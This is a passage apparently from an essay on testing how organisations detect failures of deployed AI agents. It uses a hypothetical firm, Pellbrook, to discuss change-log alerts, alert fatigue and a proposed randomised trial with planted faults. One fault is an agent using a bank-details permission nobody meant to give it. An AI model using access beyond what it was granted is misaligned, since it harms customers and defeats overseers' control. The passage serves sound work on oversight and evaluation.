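| A supervisor would catch a misread recall | That the supervisor has the time and the right documents | A live drill with a few wrong decisions hidden among real ones |
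| An alert would catch the bank-detail edits | What the alert should look for | A replay of the change log |

Suppose Pellbrook wants an alert whenever the payments service account changes bank details without a recorded phone call. An analyst takes three months of the change log, matches each change to the phone records, and notes every time the alert would have fired. On the day of the incident, it fires at 09:00 with the agent's first edit, 50 minutes before the customer complains. But the clerks' changes go through the same account. If they make 30 changes a day and forget to record one call in ten, the alert also fires three times on an ordinary day, and staff may soon stop reading it. The players could have discussed the alert all afternoon without learning this. (The figures are invented.)

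A replay can't show whether anyone would have acted on the alert, or what the agent would have tried next if a control had blocked its first edit. It also needs records that contain the relevant fact, so replaying the payment log would not reveal a misread recall.

### A fair test for agent failures

A fair test would randomly assign a large number of companies that already use similar agents to two groups. One group would run the two exercises, and the other would spend the same hours reviewing the agent's permissions and recent decisions. Comparing the exercises with doing nothing would be too easy a test, because a team that reads the access settings might find the bank-details permission faster than six people discussing a scenario.

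About six months later, the researchers would introduce two faults into a test copy of each company's agent, without telling staff which day. In one, the agent would misjudge cases it was meant to decide, and in the other it would use a permission nobody had meant to give it. Both faults would have to differ from the exercise scenarios, or the test would only measure memory. The delay matters because the Manchester exercises were still fresh when the real response began, and one responder told Skryabina and colleagues that it was hard to say whether it would have gone as well six months after the training.

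The researchers would mainly measure the number of harmful actions before the agent is stopped, the time until someone notices the problem, and the share of affected customers on the team's final list. They would also check which of the gaps found at the start each company had closed, to help separate the effect of what people learned from the effect of those fixes.

The test also needs a false alarm, such as a real recall of every blender, in which the agent correctly pays hundreds of refunds in a morning. An exercise could make staff so suspicious that they stop agents that are working properly, and a study that measured only how quickly staff stopped agents would count this as a success.

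Such a trial would be large. Suppose half the companies in the comparison group stop the agent within 30 minutes, and the exercises raise that share to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 93 companies in each group, or more if the effect were smaller.

Prashanth and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to follow up health exercises, including repeated scenarios, short decision problems given some time later, and regular audits of real work. Pellbrook could repeat both exercises after six months with new faults and audit the agent's permissions in between. If the results improved, Pellbrook still couldn't tell how much came from the exercises and how much from a new engineer or a better payments system.
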